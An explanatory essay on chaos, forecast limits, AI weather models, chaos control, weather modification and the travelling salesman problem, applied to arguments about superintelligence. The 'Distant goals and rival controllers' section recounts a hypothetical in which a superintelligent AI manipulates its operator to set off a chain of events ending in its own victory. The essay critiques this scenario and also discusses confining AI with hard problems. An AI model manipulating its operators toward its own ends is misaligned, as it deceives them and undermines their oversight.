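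*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have recently begun to rival physics-based ones at forecasting about a month ahead, where forecasts give probabilities rather than the weather on a given day. It adds that AI models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for their starting states, and can do worse on record-breaking extremes absent from the training data.

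Such networks forecast from data alone, which was once claimed to be impossible. One way to do this is to search the records for a past day that closely resembles today and see what happened next. Lorenz tried this in 1969 and found that the historical record was much too short for close matches. One later estimate was that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of data, but the networks use a different method and work with about 40 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this is partly because a network learns a smooth rule that links one state to the next, so it does not need to find a matching day. It can also apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

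### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim have challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, on a coarse grid with points one degree apart (about 110 kilometres at the equator). They ran GraphCast from ERA5's record of the atmosphere at a given moment and compared its forecast for the following days with what had happened. Then they calculated backwards through the network how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each of 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020.

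At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and at least 77% less in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim continued the adjustment over 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the typical errors in such records.

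Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the following weeks' weather. It resembles filming a pinball for thirty bounces and then searching for the launch that best reproduces the film in a simulator. The search might succeed even though nobody could have predicted the run. If the simulator is slightly wrong, the best-matching launch will also compensate for the simulator's errors.

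When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. They conclude that the adjustments correct both real errors in ERA5 and peculiarities of GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted input, which may account for some of the difference.

Vonich and Hakim think a substantial part of the correction is real. On average, the adjustments strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements independently suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But when they added the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each starting time, which the method can find only with hindsight.

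They also argue that if errors in small motions ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state could have stayed accurate for a month, so small motions may have only a weak influence on large ones. But the optimiser may instead have used GraphCast's sensitivity to its starting state to steer the simulated weather back towards the real weather, building in corrections for later disturbances that nobody could have foreseen. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change at the start can grow about a billionfold in thirty days. This explanation fits the need for more precise arithmetic beyond 14 days, since longer forecasts required finer adjustments. To show that the two-week limit is wrong, someone would have to find such starting states before the weather happens.

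### Why AI models lack the butterfly effect

AI models also differ from the atmosphere that Lorenz described because they fail to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported this in 2023, as PreventionWeb's *AI meets its match* explains. In a detailed physics-based model, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, whereas in Pangu-Weather they grow at the same moderate rate as larger ones. The network is still chaotic, but its errors grow as they do in a simple system with a fixed doubling time.

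This is largely true of newer designs too. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that produce ensembles of forecasts, all starting from one stormy day in June 2021. The differences between forecasts in an ensemble grew realistically at large scales, but the models had trouble reproducing the fast early growth at small scales.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to coarse-graining, which means keeping only the larger-scale features of a detailed description. ERA5 leaves out small motions, and most networks are trained only on snapshots that are hours apart. To test the idea, the researchers trained twelve networks of identical design on data from a simple artificial atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Some networks got more complete data than others. Those trained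 on only the slow variables, at long intervals, lacked the butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at every time step had rapid early error growth much like that of the artificial atmosphere, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network trained on less detailed data forecasts better because it learns the average influence of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions, and so avoids their fast-growing errors. In the artificial atmosphere, errors grew about eight times more slowly in the coarse network than in the true system.

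They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When they ran each network alone, skill fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour step to 2.0 days with the one-hour step. The one-hour network also showed something like the butterfly effect, though Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it was the real one. Coarse-graining may not account for the whole fall in skill. The one-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, so its errors have more chances to build up, and it also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Kieu likewise found, with a much simpler network, that one big step to the target day gave better forecasts than many small ones.

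These results cast doubt on any attempt to measure the atmosphere's predictability limit inside an AI model. Two runs of GraphCast may stay close for a long time because the network lacks the small motions that would drive them apart in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim avoid this problem by comparing their forecasts with the recorded weather, but they face the problem of hindsight. The best estimates of the limit therefore still come from detailed physics-based simulations, which put it at roughly two to three weeks for large weather patterns.

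Lorenz's 1963 argument is still the firmest part of the case for a limit on weather forecasting. It implies that the irregular part of the weather eventually becomes unpredictable, but does not establish when. A finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted is well supported by simulations and turbulence theory, but remains unproved. If there is such a limit, even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster who could observe the weather but not influence it would gain perhaps one or two weeks over present forecasts. The gain could be larger if small-scale air motions matter less than Lorenz thought.

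### What stays predictable

Even a strict two-week cap applies only to the irregular, day-to-day part of the weather. Anyone can predict that next July will be warmer than next January in London, because the yearly cycle repeats. Lorenz's 1975 paper also considers departures from the normal cycle, such as an unusually cold winter. These can remain predictable for longer when something that changes slowly influences the weather. Sea-surface temperature is the standard example. If warm water in part of the ocean makes certain weather more likely, and the water cools slowly, a forecaster can predict a season's average conditions without knowing the weather on any day in it. The best-known case is El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.

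Lorenz saw no reason why all such averages should share one prediction horizon. He suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He was also happy to forecast that the next ice age would not begin within a century, and saw only a bare possibility that he was wrong.

He distinguished these forecasts from a second kind, which predict how the climate would differ if the conditions that shape it changed. His example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. Estimating the resulting warming doesn't require an accurate starting state, because the estimate concerns the statistics of many possible years, not the order in which particular storms arrive. Errors in the model matter much more than errors in the starting state.

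Such questions are difficult for a different reason. Beucler and colleagues note that nobody has data on the conditions involved, since some have not occurred yet and others never will, so a network can't learn the answer from past weather alone. Lorenz also raised the possibility that the atmosphere, oceans and land could settle into more than one lasting climate under the same conditions. Chance might then determine which one prevailed.

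## Steering chaotic systems: laboratory experiments, spacecraft and weather

The two-week limit applies to a forecaster who observes the weather but cannot influence it. The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer forecasting, hoped to influence the weather as well as predict it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who heard him lecture at Princeton in about 1950, summarised the idea in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." This well-known saying is attributed to von Neumann, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* lists the words as Dyson's description, not a direct quotation. Gwern, who uses the saying against arguments from computational complexity, also doubts that von Neumann put it exactly this way. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) offers better evidence of the ambition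 itself, reporting that von Neumann listed weather modification among the possible results of his research when he applied for funding to run forecasts on the ENIAC computer in 1950.

As Dyson remembered the lecture, von Neumann wanted to find places where the atmosphere was unstable and disturb them slightly. Aircraft carrying smoke generators would change how much sunlight a patch of air absorbed, and cooling the right patch early enough would stop a hurricane from forming. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. Dyson thought chaos ruined the plan, because a small push to a chaotic flow usually produces another chaotic flow that is just as hard to predict. His objection is fair for a single push but much weaker against an agent who keeps observing and pushing, as three researchers at the University of Maryland showed in 1990.

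### Holding a chaotic system on an unstable orbit

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) starts from the fact that a typical chaotic system has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are courses that the system would repeat forever if it started exactly on one. These orbits are all unstable, so the slightest deviation grows and the system moves away. But it returns close to each of them at irregular intervals. A controller therefore only has to keep the system near an orbit that it already approaches, rather than force it into a new motion.

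The controller first records the system for a while. It finds repeating orbits by looking for places where the system nearly returns to an earlier state after one or a few cycles, and it picks the orbit that best suits its purpose. Near that orbit, it measures how fast small deviations grow or shrink in each direction, and how far the orbit shifts when one adjustable setting, such as a voltage or a magnetic field, changes slightly. It waits until the system comes close to the chosen orbit, then changes the setting just enough that, one cycle later, the state lies on a line along which deviations shrink by themselves. Noise and small errors push the state off again, so the controller measures and corrects on every cycle. It doesn't need equations for the system, because it gets all the quantities from the recordings.

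Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

next x = r x (1 − x).

When the setting r is 3.8, the numbers jump chaotically. The value 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.7368, would stay the same forever, but close to it each step multiplies a deviation by about −1.8. A deviation of 0.01 therefore grows to nearly 0.1 in four steps. To prevent this, the controller changes r by about 9.3 times the current deviation. For a deviation of 0.01, it raises r from 3.8 to about 3.893, a change of 2.4%. The next deviation is about 0.0008 instead of 0.018, and a second, far smaller correction reduces it to about 0.000006. The controller never has to predict more than one step ahead.

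An agent limited to small corrections has to wait longer before it can start. If the numbers fell evenly between 0 and 1, they would come within 0.01 of the chosen point about once in 50 steps, and within 0.001 about once in 500. The wait grows faster in systems with more dimensions as the corrections shrink. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait and tested it on a two-dimensional map. With their settings, corrections a tenth as large make the wait about fifteen times longer.

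Noise limits how small the maximum correction can be. If the largest allowed correction can cancel every random disturbance, the state never escapes the orbit. A rare larger disturbance knocks the state away, and the controller has to wait until it comes close again. In Ott and colleagues' simulations with noise, the state stayed near the target for long stretches, interrupted by bursts of chaotic motion that became rarer as the noise got weaker.

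Ott and colleagues thought chaos could be an advantage. If a machine runs in a stable cycle, small adjustments change that cycle only slightly, so a substantial improvement requires rebuilding the machine. A chaotic machine passes near many different cycles, and small adjustments can hold it to whichever works best or switch it to another as needs change. They speculated that brains may use chaos for this kind of flexibility. But the method only selects among motions the system already has, so it won't help if none of them achieves the goal.

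### A magnetic ribbon held for 64 hours

Ditto, Rauseo and Spano tested the method in 1990 on a metal ribbon that becomes stiffer or softer as the magnetic field around it changes. The ribbon, as Boccaletti and colleagues describe it, was 100 mm long, 3 mm wide and 0.025 mm thick. Ditto's team clamped the bottom 35 mm and left the rest free to sway. A magnetic field alternating 0.85 times a second made the ribbon move chaotically, and an optical sensor measured its position once per cycle.

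The researchers used these measurements to work out where the ribbon's motion nearly repeated itself and how deviations grew there. They made the corrections with a second, steady magnetic field. Their computer took about a thousandth of a cycle to calculate and apply each one. With corrections of at most 9%, they kept the ribbon on an orbit that repeated every cycle for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. They could also hold it to an orbit that repeated every two cycles, and switch between the two at will.

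Nobody could have predicted the ribbon's free motion over anything close to 200,000 cycles, but the researchers needed to forecast only one cycle at a time because they based each correction on a new measurement. This is the clearest physical evidence that a short prediction horizon does not by itself prevent long-term control.

Other groups soon controlled electronic circuits, lasers, chemical reactions and fluids. One fluid experiment used a physical system closely resembling the three-variable convection model that Lorenz studied in 1963. Singer and Bau filled an upright ring-shaped tube with fluid, heated the lower half and cooled the upper half. The fluid circulated around the ring and reversed direction at irregular times. When they adjusted the heater in proportion to the temperature difference between the two sides of the ring, the erratic oscillations stopped.

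Some systems were harder to control. In a piece of rabbit heart muscle, the experimenters could make the next beat come earlier but not later, so they could correct in only one direction. A controller kept a laser that produced strong green light steady, but it needed new settings when the power supplied to the laser changed. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still described the control of patterns spread out over space as an open question. They named turbulent flows, of which the atmosphere is one, among the applications that a solution would open up.

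### Large changes from small pushes

A ribbon that sways almost once a second soon comes near any common orbit, but some states are so rare that waiting for them would take too long. Troy Shinbrot and colleagues proposed a faster way to reach them, called targeting, in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990). It relies on the same exponential growth of small differences that ruins forecasts. After enough steps, a narrow range of possible pushes leads to a wide range of possible states. The agent calculates where each push would lead and chooses one that reaches the target.

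Suppose each step multiplies small differences by a, and the agent can shift the state by a fraction δ of the system's whole range. The push then makes a full-sized difference after about

ln(1/δ)/ln a

steps. If a is 5, as in the simple calculation for a pinball bounce, a push of one millionth of the range takes about nine steps. A push a thousand times weaker takes only about four more. The logarithm that makes extra precision nearly worthless to a forecaster also makes weakness cheap for an agent who pushes.

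Targeting can be far faster than waiting. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) gives an example from a mathematical model in which the uncontrolled system would typically take 10¹⁰ units of time to come near the desired state, while targeting brought it there in about 10. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues gave the first laboratory demonstration in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (1992), rapidly moving an experimental system from an arbitrary state to a chosen one.

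Targeting is harder than holding an orbit. If a push takes nine steps to work, the agent has to calculate its effect over all nine, and any unknown disturbance during those steps grows just as the push does. The 1990 method worked despite small amounts of noise and small errors in the model, but when these are larger, the agent has to measure again along the way and correct its aim.

Spaceflight engineers had exploited this sensitivity before the theory existed. In 1978 NASA launched ISEE-3 to study the solar wind from an orbit around a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth, towards the Sun. A spacecraft there can keep pace with the Earth, but its position is unstable, so a slight push can send it somewhere quite different. By the time the main mission ended in 1981, the craft's battery had died, but 75% of its original 91 kg of fuel remained, according to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015).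 A team led by Robert Farquhar of NASA proposed using the craft to visit a comet.

The thrusters began moving ISEE-3 away from its post on 10 June 1982. LePage's *The ICE mission* describes a plan with 18 months of long loops around the Earth and Moon, 37 engine firings and five passes of the Moon. The last pass, on 22 December 1983, took the craft within 120 km of the Moon and through its shadow. ISEE-3 had no battery, so it would lose power for 28 minutes, and engineers feared that its fuel might freeze and burst the pipes, but the craft survived. According to Space College, it passed within 7,862 km of comet Giacobini–Zinner on 11 September 1985, becoming the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

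ISEE-3 had at most about 68 kg of fuel for all these manoeuvres, which was enough because the Moon's gravity did much of the steering. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) attributes the low fuel consumption to sensitive dependence in the three-body problem, the motion of three bodies under each other's gravity. daviddarling.info describes the controllers' approach as trial and error. They did not have the Maryland method, which came eight years later.

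The flight is good evidence that chaos can save an agent effort, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Space is nearly free of friction and gusts, physicists know the equations of motion very accurately, and radio tracking shows where a spacecraft is. The motion is also slow. The 37 firings were spread over 18 months, about one every two weeks, so the engineers had plenty of time to measure the result of each before calculating the next.

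### The price of control

A controller has to receive information at least as fast as the system's instability creates uncertainty. Suppose a controller knows only that a deviation lies somewhere within a range of width w, and each step multiplies deviations by a. After one step, the range is aw wide. A push can move the range but cannot narrow it. Only a new measurement can do that. A message of R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases, so at best it narrows the range to

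aw/2^R.

If 2^R is smaller than a, the range grows on every step, and the controller eventually loses control of the system, however cleverly it acts. With any noise, it needs more than log₂ a bits per step. This result, called the data-rate theorem, applies to every agent. When deviations grow in several directions, the requirements for each direction add up.

For a growth factor of 5, the minimum is about 2.3 bits per step, the same rate that Cecconi and colleagues calculated for just tracking a chaotic system. An ordinary sensor can supply that, and the controller can keep working as long as the sensor does.

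The controller also needs an actuator, some device that pushes the system, and the actuator has to be strong enough. If it can shift the state by at most U in one step, and noise can shift it by up to W, the controller can bring back only deviations smaller than

(U − W)/(a − 1).

With a growth factor of 5, no noise and an actuator that moves the state by 1 mm, the controller must correct every deviation before it exceeds a quarter of a millimetre. If noise can move the state as far as the actuator can, the controller can't guarantee control.

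Waiting d steps before responding also multiplies the deviation by a^d, so with a factor of 5, a three-step delay requires a push 125 times as strong. The ribbon swayed slowly enough to leave time for calculation, but some lasers fluctuate faster than a computer can work out the correction. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with this by calculating each correction one or more cycles before applying it, which gains time but requires a longer forecast. If the agent loses contact with the system altogether, it can only forecast what the system will do, and it has only until the prediction horizon to restore contact.

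More intelligence could help an agent choose better orbits, estimate the state from fewer measurements and find pushes that achieve more with less force. It can't lower the minimum data rate or move anything without an actuator. The differences in performance among the laboratory systems came largely from how quickly and strongly the experimenters could push them.

### Weather control in simulations

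Weather is much harder to control than a ribbon because it has far more directions in which deviations grow. The amount of information required may not be the main obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller had to manage a million patches of air in which errors double every hour. In theory, it would need at least 24 million bits of information a day, or about 3 megabytes, which a phone can receive in a few seconds. Real instruments would have to collect far more, because most of what they measure is irrelevant to the task. The controller would also need a way to push all million patches.

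The American meteorologist Ross Hoffman revived von Neumann's idea in 2002, when he proposed a way to control the global weather. His system would observe the atmosphere in detail, forecast it, calculate small disturbances that would steer it towards a better outcome, and repeat the process as new observations came in. Possible tools included reflectors in orbit and changes to aircraft routes, since aircraft trails affect sunlight and heat.

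Hoffman and his colleagues then tested the calculation on computer models of real hurricanes. For Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992, they searched for the smallest change to the starting state that would put the storm about 100 km further west six hours later. The change they found altered temperatures over a wide area, mostly by a few tenths of a degree but by nearly 2 °C at most. In another simulation, they found changes that reduced Hurricane Andrew's damaging winds.

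A change of one degree looks small in a weather model, but warming a block of air 100 km square and 1 km deep by that much takes about 3 terawatt-hours, roughly what all the world's power stations generate in an hour. The disturbances had to be large partly because they had only six hours to grow. Starting several days earlier would allow smaller ones, but the planners would then have to know days in advance exactly how each would develop.

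Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun of the Japanese research institute RIKEN examined this trade-off in 2022 with what they called a control simulation experiment. One run of a model stands in for nature. A simulated forecaster receives only noisy measurements of that run and uses them to make an ensemble of forecasts. When the forecasts show an unwanted event, the forecaster applies a small push to the "nature" run and continues observing. This setup is more realistic than Hoffman's hurricane calculations, in which the researchers could alter a starting state that they knew completely.

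They used Lorenz's three-variable model, whose state circles irregularly around one of two centres and occasionally switches to the other. According to ThatsMaths, tiny disturbances kept the state circling the same centre. Longer forecasts allowed the forecaster to push earlier and more gently, with pushes less than 3% of the size of the measurement errors. In a later experiment, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a model with 40 variables arranged in a ring, like weather stations around a circle of latitude, and reduced the number of extreme events over simulated periods of a hundred years.

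These experiments show that an agent with imperfect measurements can steer a simple chaotic model away from bad outcomes, and that better forecasts let it do so with less intervention. But in both cases the forecaster used the same equations as the "nature" run and could add its pushes directly to the variables. Nobody has a perfect model of the real atmosphere or can directly set variables such as wind speed.

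In 2021 the Japanese government added weather control to its Moonshot programme of long-term research, with the goal of making society safe from extreme winds and rain by 2050. The programme funds simulations, research into physical ways of intervening in the weather, and work on the ethical and legal questions.

AI weather models greatly reduce the computation needed to find effective pushes. Vonich and Hakim reproduced past weather by working backwards through GraphCast, and a planner could use the same method with a desired storm track as the goal. Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, used a related search to attack GenCast, another Google DeepMind model. By altering less than 0.1% of its input measurements, they could make it forecast hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain that the original measurements did not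 support.

Vonich and Hakim changed only forecasts of the weather, and their results illustrate the main danger of planning interventions this way. A search through a network will find whatever changes most affect its output, including some that work only because the network is wrong. Their adjusted starting states improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts far less than GraphCast's, and the real atmosphere might respond even less. AI models also lack the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that a planner would want to exploit to steer the weather with small pushes. A planner could check each candidate in a detailed physics-based model, which would take much more computation, but the final test would have to be on the real atmosphere.

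### Cloud seeding and hurricane experiments

Actual weather modification has been far more modest. In cloud seeding, an aircraft or a generator on the ground releases particles, usually of silver iodide, into a cloud that contains water droplets colder than freezing point. The droplets freeze onto the particles, grow and fall as snow. This slightly increases precipitation from a suitable cloud. It does not use the exponential growth of small disturbances to redirect the weather, so even complete success would provide little evidence about whether chaotic control can work outdoors.

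The best direct measurements of cloud seeding come from a project in Idaho in January 2017. An aircraft seeded clouds while flying back and forth across the wind, and on three occasions radar showed snow falling in the same zigzag pattern, where there was little or no natural snow. Katja Friedrich and colleagues calculated in 2020 that just over two hours of seeding had produced about 700,000 cubic metres of water, enough to fill about 280 Olympic swimming pools. It was spread so thinly that the gauges it passed over recorded only 0.05 to 0.3 mm.

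Seeding therefore works in some clouds, but it is harder to establish whether it adds much water over a season. In Wyoming, researchers ran a randomised trial over six winters, seeding one of two neighbouring mountain ranges and comparing the snowfall. They estimated an increase of about 3%, which could easily have been due to chance. A seven-year randomised trial in Israel found an increase of 1.8%, also indistinguishable from chance, and the Israeli authorities stopped the programme.

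Between 1961 and 1971, researchers in an American project called Stormfury used aircraft to seed four hurricanes on eight days, hoping to disrupt the ring of strong winds around the eye. The winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days, but meteorologists later found that hurricanes often go through the same changes without seeding, and that they contain too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect. The government ended the project in 1983.

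Hoffman could run his model of Iniki with and without the disturbance and attribute every difference to it. Stormfury's effects were harder to measure because nobody can rerun a real hurricane. To detect an effect of a few per cent against the natural variation, researchers need many comparable storms, and few storms are comparable. This slows learning for any agent, however intelligent, unless its effects leave a clear signature like the zigzags in Idaho. A good enough model of the atmosphere would reduce the number of trials needed, but people would still have to confirm its predictions with real interventions.

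No published field experiment has steered a large weather system to a chosen place with small, calculated disturbances. The evidence that this is possible comes from models and from much simpler laboratory systems. The failed trials are weak evidence about how much control is achievable, because none combined detailed observation, good forecasts and frequent correction in the way Hoffman proposed.

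### Distant goals and rival controllers

Controlling chaos also has limits that better equipment would not remove. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a story sometimes told about superintelligent AI, in which the AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a long chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. The essay argues that no intelligence could plan this, because at some point the chain would pass through something chaotic. It accepts that weather is partly controllable, but only by someone who adjusts the inputs every day as new uncertainty appears.

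The argument succeeds against plans that depend on one push and a long forecast. An agent might want a dry day in Tokyo 60 days from now. Almost anything it does to the air today will probably affect that day's weather, but it can't tell which actions would make the day drier and which wetter. It has to wait until the day comes within the prediction horizon, which leaves less time for a push to grow. If disturbances double every day, a push made three days ahead must be 128 times as strong as one made ten days ahead. The shorter the prediction horizon, the more energy and equipment steering takes, and for some goals no push within the agent's means will be strong enough.

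Goals that do not specify a date or place are easier to achieve. Miyoshi and Sun's forecaster wanted to keep the model in one regime, and anywhere in that regime would do. Ditto and his colleagues could wait for the ribbon to come near its orbit because it didn't matter when that first happened. An agent who wants fewer floods over a decade can likewise wait for good opportunities to intervene. The argument from chaos is therefore strongest when the goal is a particular event at a particular distant time and the agent cannot correct its course.

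Rival agents are a different obstacle. A rival's actions count as noise in the formula for the size of the push, and an agent can no longer guarantee control if its rival can push equally hard at unpredictable moments. Greater intelligence would be valuable here. An agent that noticed a rival's push one step earlier could cancel it with a fifth of the force if the growth factor were 5, and one that could anticipate the push would no longer have to treat it as noise. However, the rival can also use the system's sensitivity, and destroying a carefully arranged outcome usually takes less skill than arranging it, because nearly any disturbance will do.

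With weather, the rivals could well be neighbouring countries. A push that moves a hurricane away from one country's coast may bring it closer to another's, and the second country's government would have reason to push it back. An international convention in force since 1978 bans the hostile use of weather modification, but it does not settle who may divert a storm for peaceful purposes, or who pays if it does damage elsewhere.

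## The travelling salesman problem: exact answers, good approximations and their limits

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start, given the distances between them. It is the simplest version of planning a delivery round. The planner faces no chaos and usually no rival, and the map holds all the information needed, so the difficulty lies in the number of possible routes. The problem is NP-hard, and sceptics use it as an example of a problem that more intelligence would hardly help to solve.

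With 20 cities and a fixed start, the salesman has 19 choices for the next stop, 18 for the one after that, and so on. A tour has the same length in either direction, so there are 19!/2 different tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would take about two years to check them all.

In 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method. Suppose the salesman has visited every city in a set S and is now in city j. The best way to finish the tour doesn't depend on the order in which he visited the others, so the computer has to remember only the shortest path for each combination of S and j. If C(S, j) is the length of that path and d(i, j) is the distance from i to j, then

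C(S, j) = the smallest value of C(S without j, i) + d(i, j),

where i runs through the other cities in S. There are about 2ⁿ sets, n possible values of j and n of i, so the whole calculation takes about n²2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸, which takes the same computer less than half a second.

The number of steps still slightly more than doubles with every extra city. At a billion steps a second, 40 cities take about 20 days and 60 take about 130,000 years. A computer a million times faster would solve 60 cities in seven weeks. A millionfold increase in computing power adds only about 20 cities, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

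More than sixty years later, nobody has found a method for ordinary computers that lowers the 2 in 2ⁿ for arbitrary distances, according to Miyamoto's *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (2026). Miyamoto's quantum algorithm takes about 1.71ⁿ steps, so a million times more computing would add about 26 cities instead of 20. An easier related problem asks only whether a network of one-way links contains any tour through all its nodes. Koana and Kumabe solve it in about 1.913ⁿ steps in *Breaking the 2^n barrier for directed hamiltonicity* (2026). The new 3-SAT methods that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 don't obviously help, because a tour has to form a single connected loop. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT takes too many variables for those methods to give a speedup.

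### Naam's argument from complexity to weak AI

Ramez Naam applied this kind of growth to AI. He argued that most interesting problems become harder much faster than they become larger, and that designing a more intelligent mind is very likely one of them. In his example, which Gwern quotes, the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, so an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

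A designer twice as able as the team can handle twice the difficulty, so under the square law it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as able as the team. That is about 70% of the designer's own ability. But the calculation assumes that the team can design nothing more able than itself, while the example begins with the team designing something twice as able.

Naam's follow-up post avoids this problem by starting with a mind of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. If each generation has the same time and computing power, the square law then gives successors of about 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, levelling off at 4. On these assumptions, Naam is right that there is no runaway growth, but he has not shown that AI would be weak. A mind four times as able as its entire design team could be extremely powerful. Gwern also objects that an AI could obtain more computing power,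 and that it could always make an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

Naam's argument from complexity to weak AI depends on every step in the chain of premises that Gwern reconstructed, from NP-hard tasks to small rewards. Naam lists the travelling salesman problem as one of his hard cases, specifying in brackets that he means exact solutions. Mathematicians have worked on the problem long enough to test each step.

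### Exact tours through tens of thousands of cities

NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't identify which instances are hard. Real maps seem to be far from the worst, and the most successful exact method exploits this. In *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues trace the method to 1954 work by George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson, and call it the only known tool for solving problems with more than several hundred cities.

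The method begins with an easier problem, in which a tour may use fractions of a link as long as the fractions at each city add up to 2, one for arriving and one for leaving. Computers can solve this quickly by linear programming, a standard way to find the best values under linear constraints. The answer may contain half-links or separate loops, which no real tour can have, but its length is a lower bound because no real tour can be shorter. The program then adds a rule that every real tour satisfies but this answer violates, for example that at least two links must leave each group of cities, and solves the problem again. When new rules stop helping, it splits the problem into two cases, with and without a particular link. Once the lower bound reaches the length of a tour that someone has already found, that tour must be the shortest.

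Dantzig and his colleagues solved a problem with 49 cities. By 2006 the method had solved one with 85,900 points on a computer chip. More recently, the University of Waterloo's *korea81998* gave the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, based on estimated walking times between all 3.4 billion pairs of bars. The walk would take just over 178 days. Held and Karp's method would have needed a number of steps nearly 25,000 digits long.

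The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives the cost of four earlier tours, with the computer time converted to years on a single processor core:

| Stops | Year solved | Computer time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 97 years | 6 months |
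| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 43 years | 2 months |

The Dutch problem had 8,225 more stops than the British one but took about two-fifths of the computer time. For problems like these, the number of stops is a poor guide to difficulty, and the solvers also improved their methods as they gained experience.

These records also count against the premise that a better agent can solve only slightly larger problems. From 1954 to 2006, the largest solved problem grew about 1,750-fold. Faster computers contributed, but a billionfold increase in speed adds only about 30 cities to the problems Held and Karp's method can solve, so the growth also depended on a better method. Naam considers an agent that applies the same method with more computing power. A more intelligent agent might find a different method, as Dantzig and his colleagues did.

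The sceptic can point out that progress has since slowed. The University of Waterloo's *TSP Test Data* includes a 100,000-city problem whose best tour draws the Mona Lisa, and solving it exactly would still set a world record. Exact solutions may well start to require a very large amount of computation somewhere near this size, at least with known methods.

Much larger problems become manageable if a nearly perfect tour is good enough. The World TSP has 1,904,711 cities, and Gwern reports that by 2007 a tour had been found within 0.0474% of the shortest. The figure is now 0.0471%, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. The best tour so far, found by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, is 7.5 million km long and at most about 3,500 km longer than the shortest. The true gap may be smaller, because it is measured against a lower bound from 2007 that could be below the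 length of the shortest tour. The record tour of 2003 was already within about 0.083% of that bound, so the improvement since then is less than 0.04 percentage points.

### Hardness as a substitute for intelligence

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, makes the sceptical case more generally. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that applies to every solver, however clever. His first example is the travelling salesman problem. He concludes that a superintelligence would face naturally occurring hard problems just as people do, and suggests that engineers could use such problems to confine AI systems, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

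Adams is right that hardness is a property of the problem, so a proof of hardness also applies to methods nobody has imagined yet. Few claims about what a superintelligence could do have such a firm basis. He is also right that these limits hold "in the pure land of bits", where many people assume a superintelligence could compute whatever it liked.

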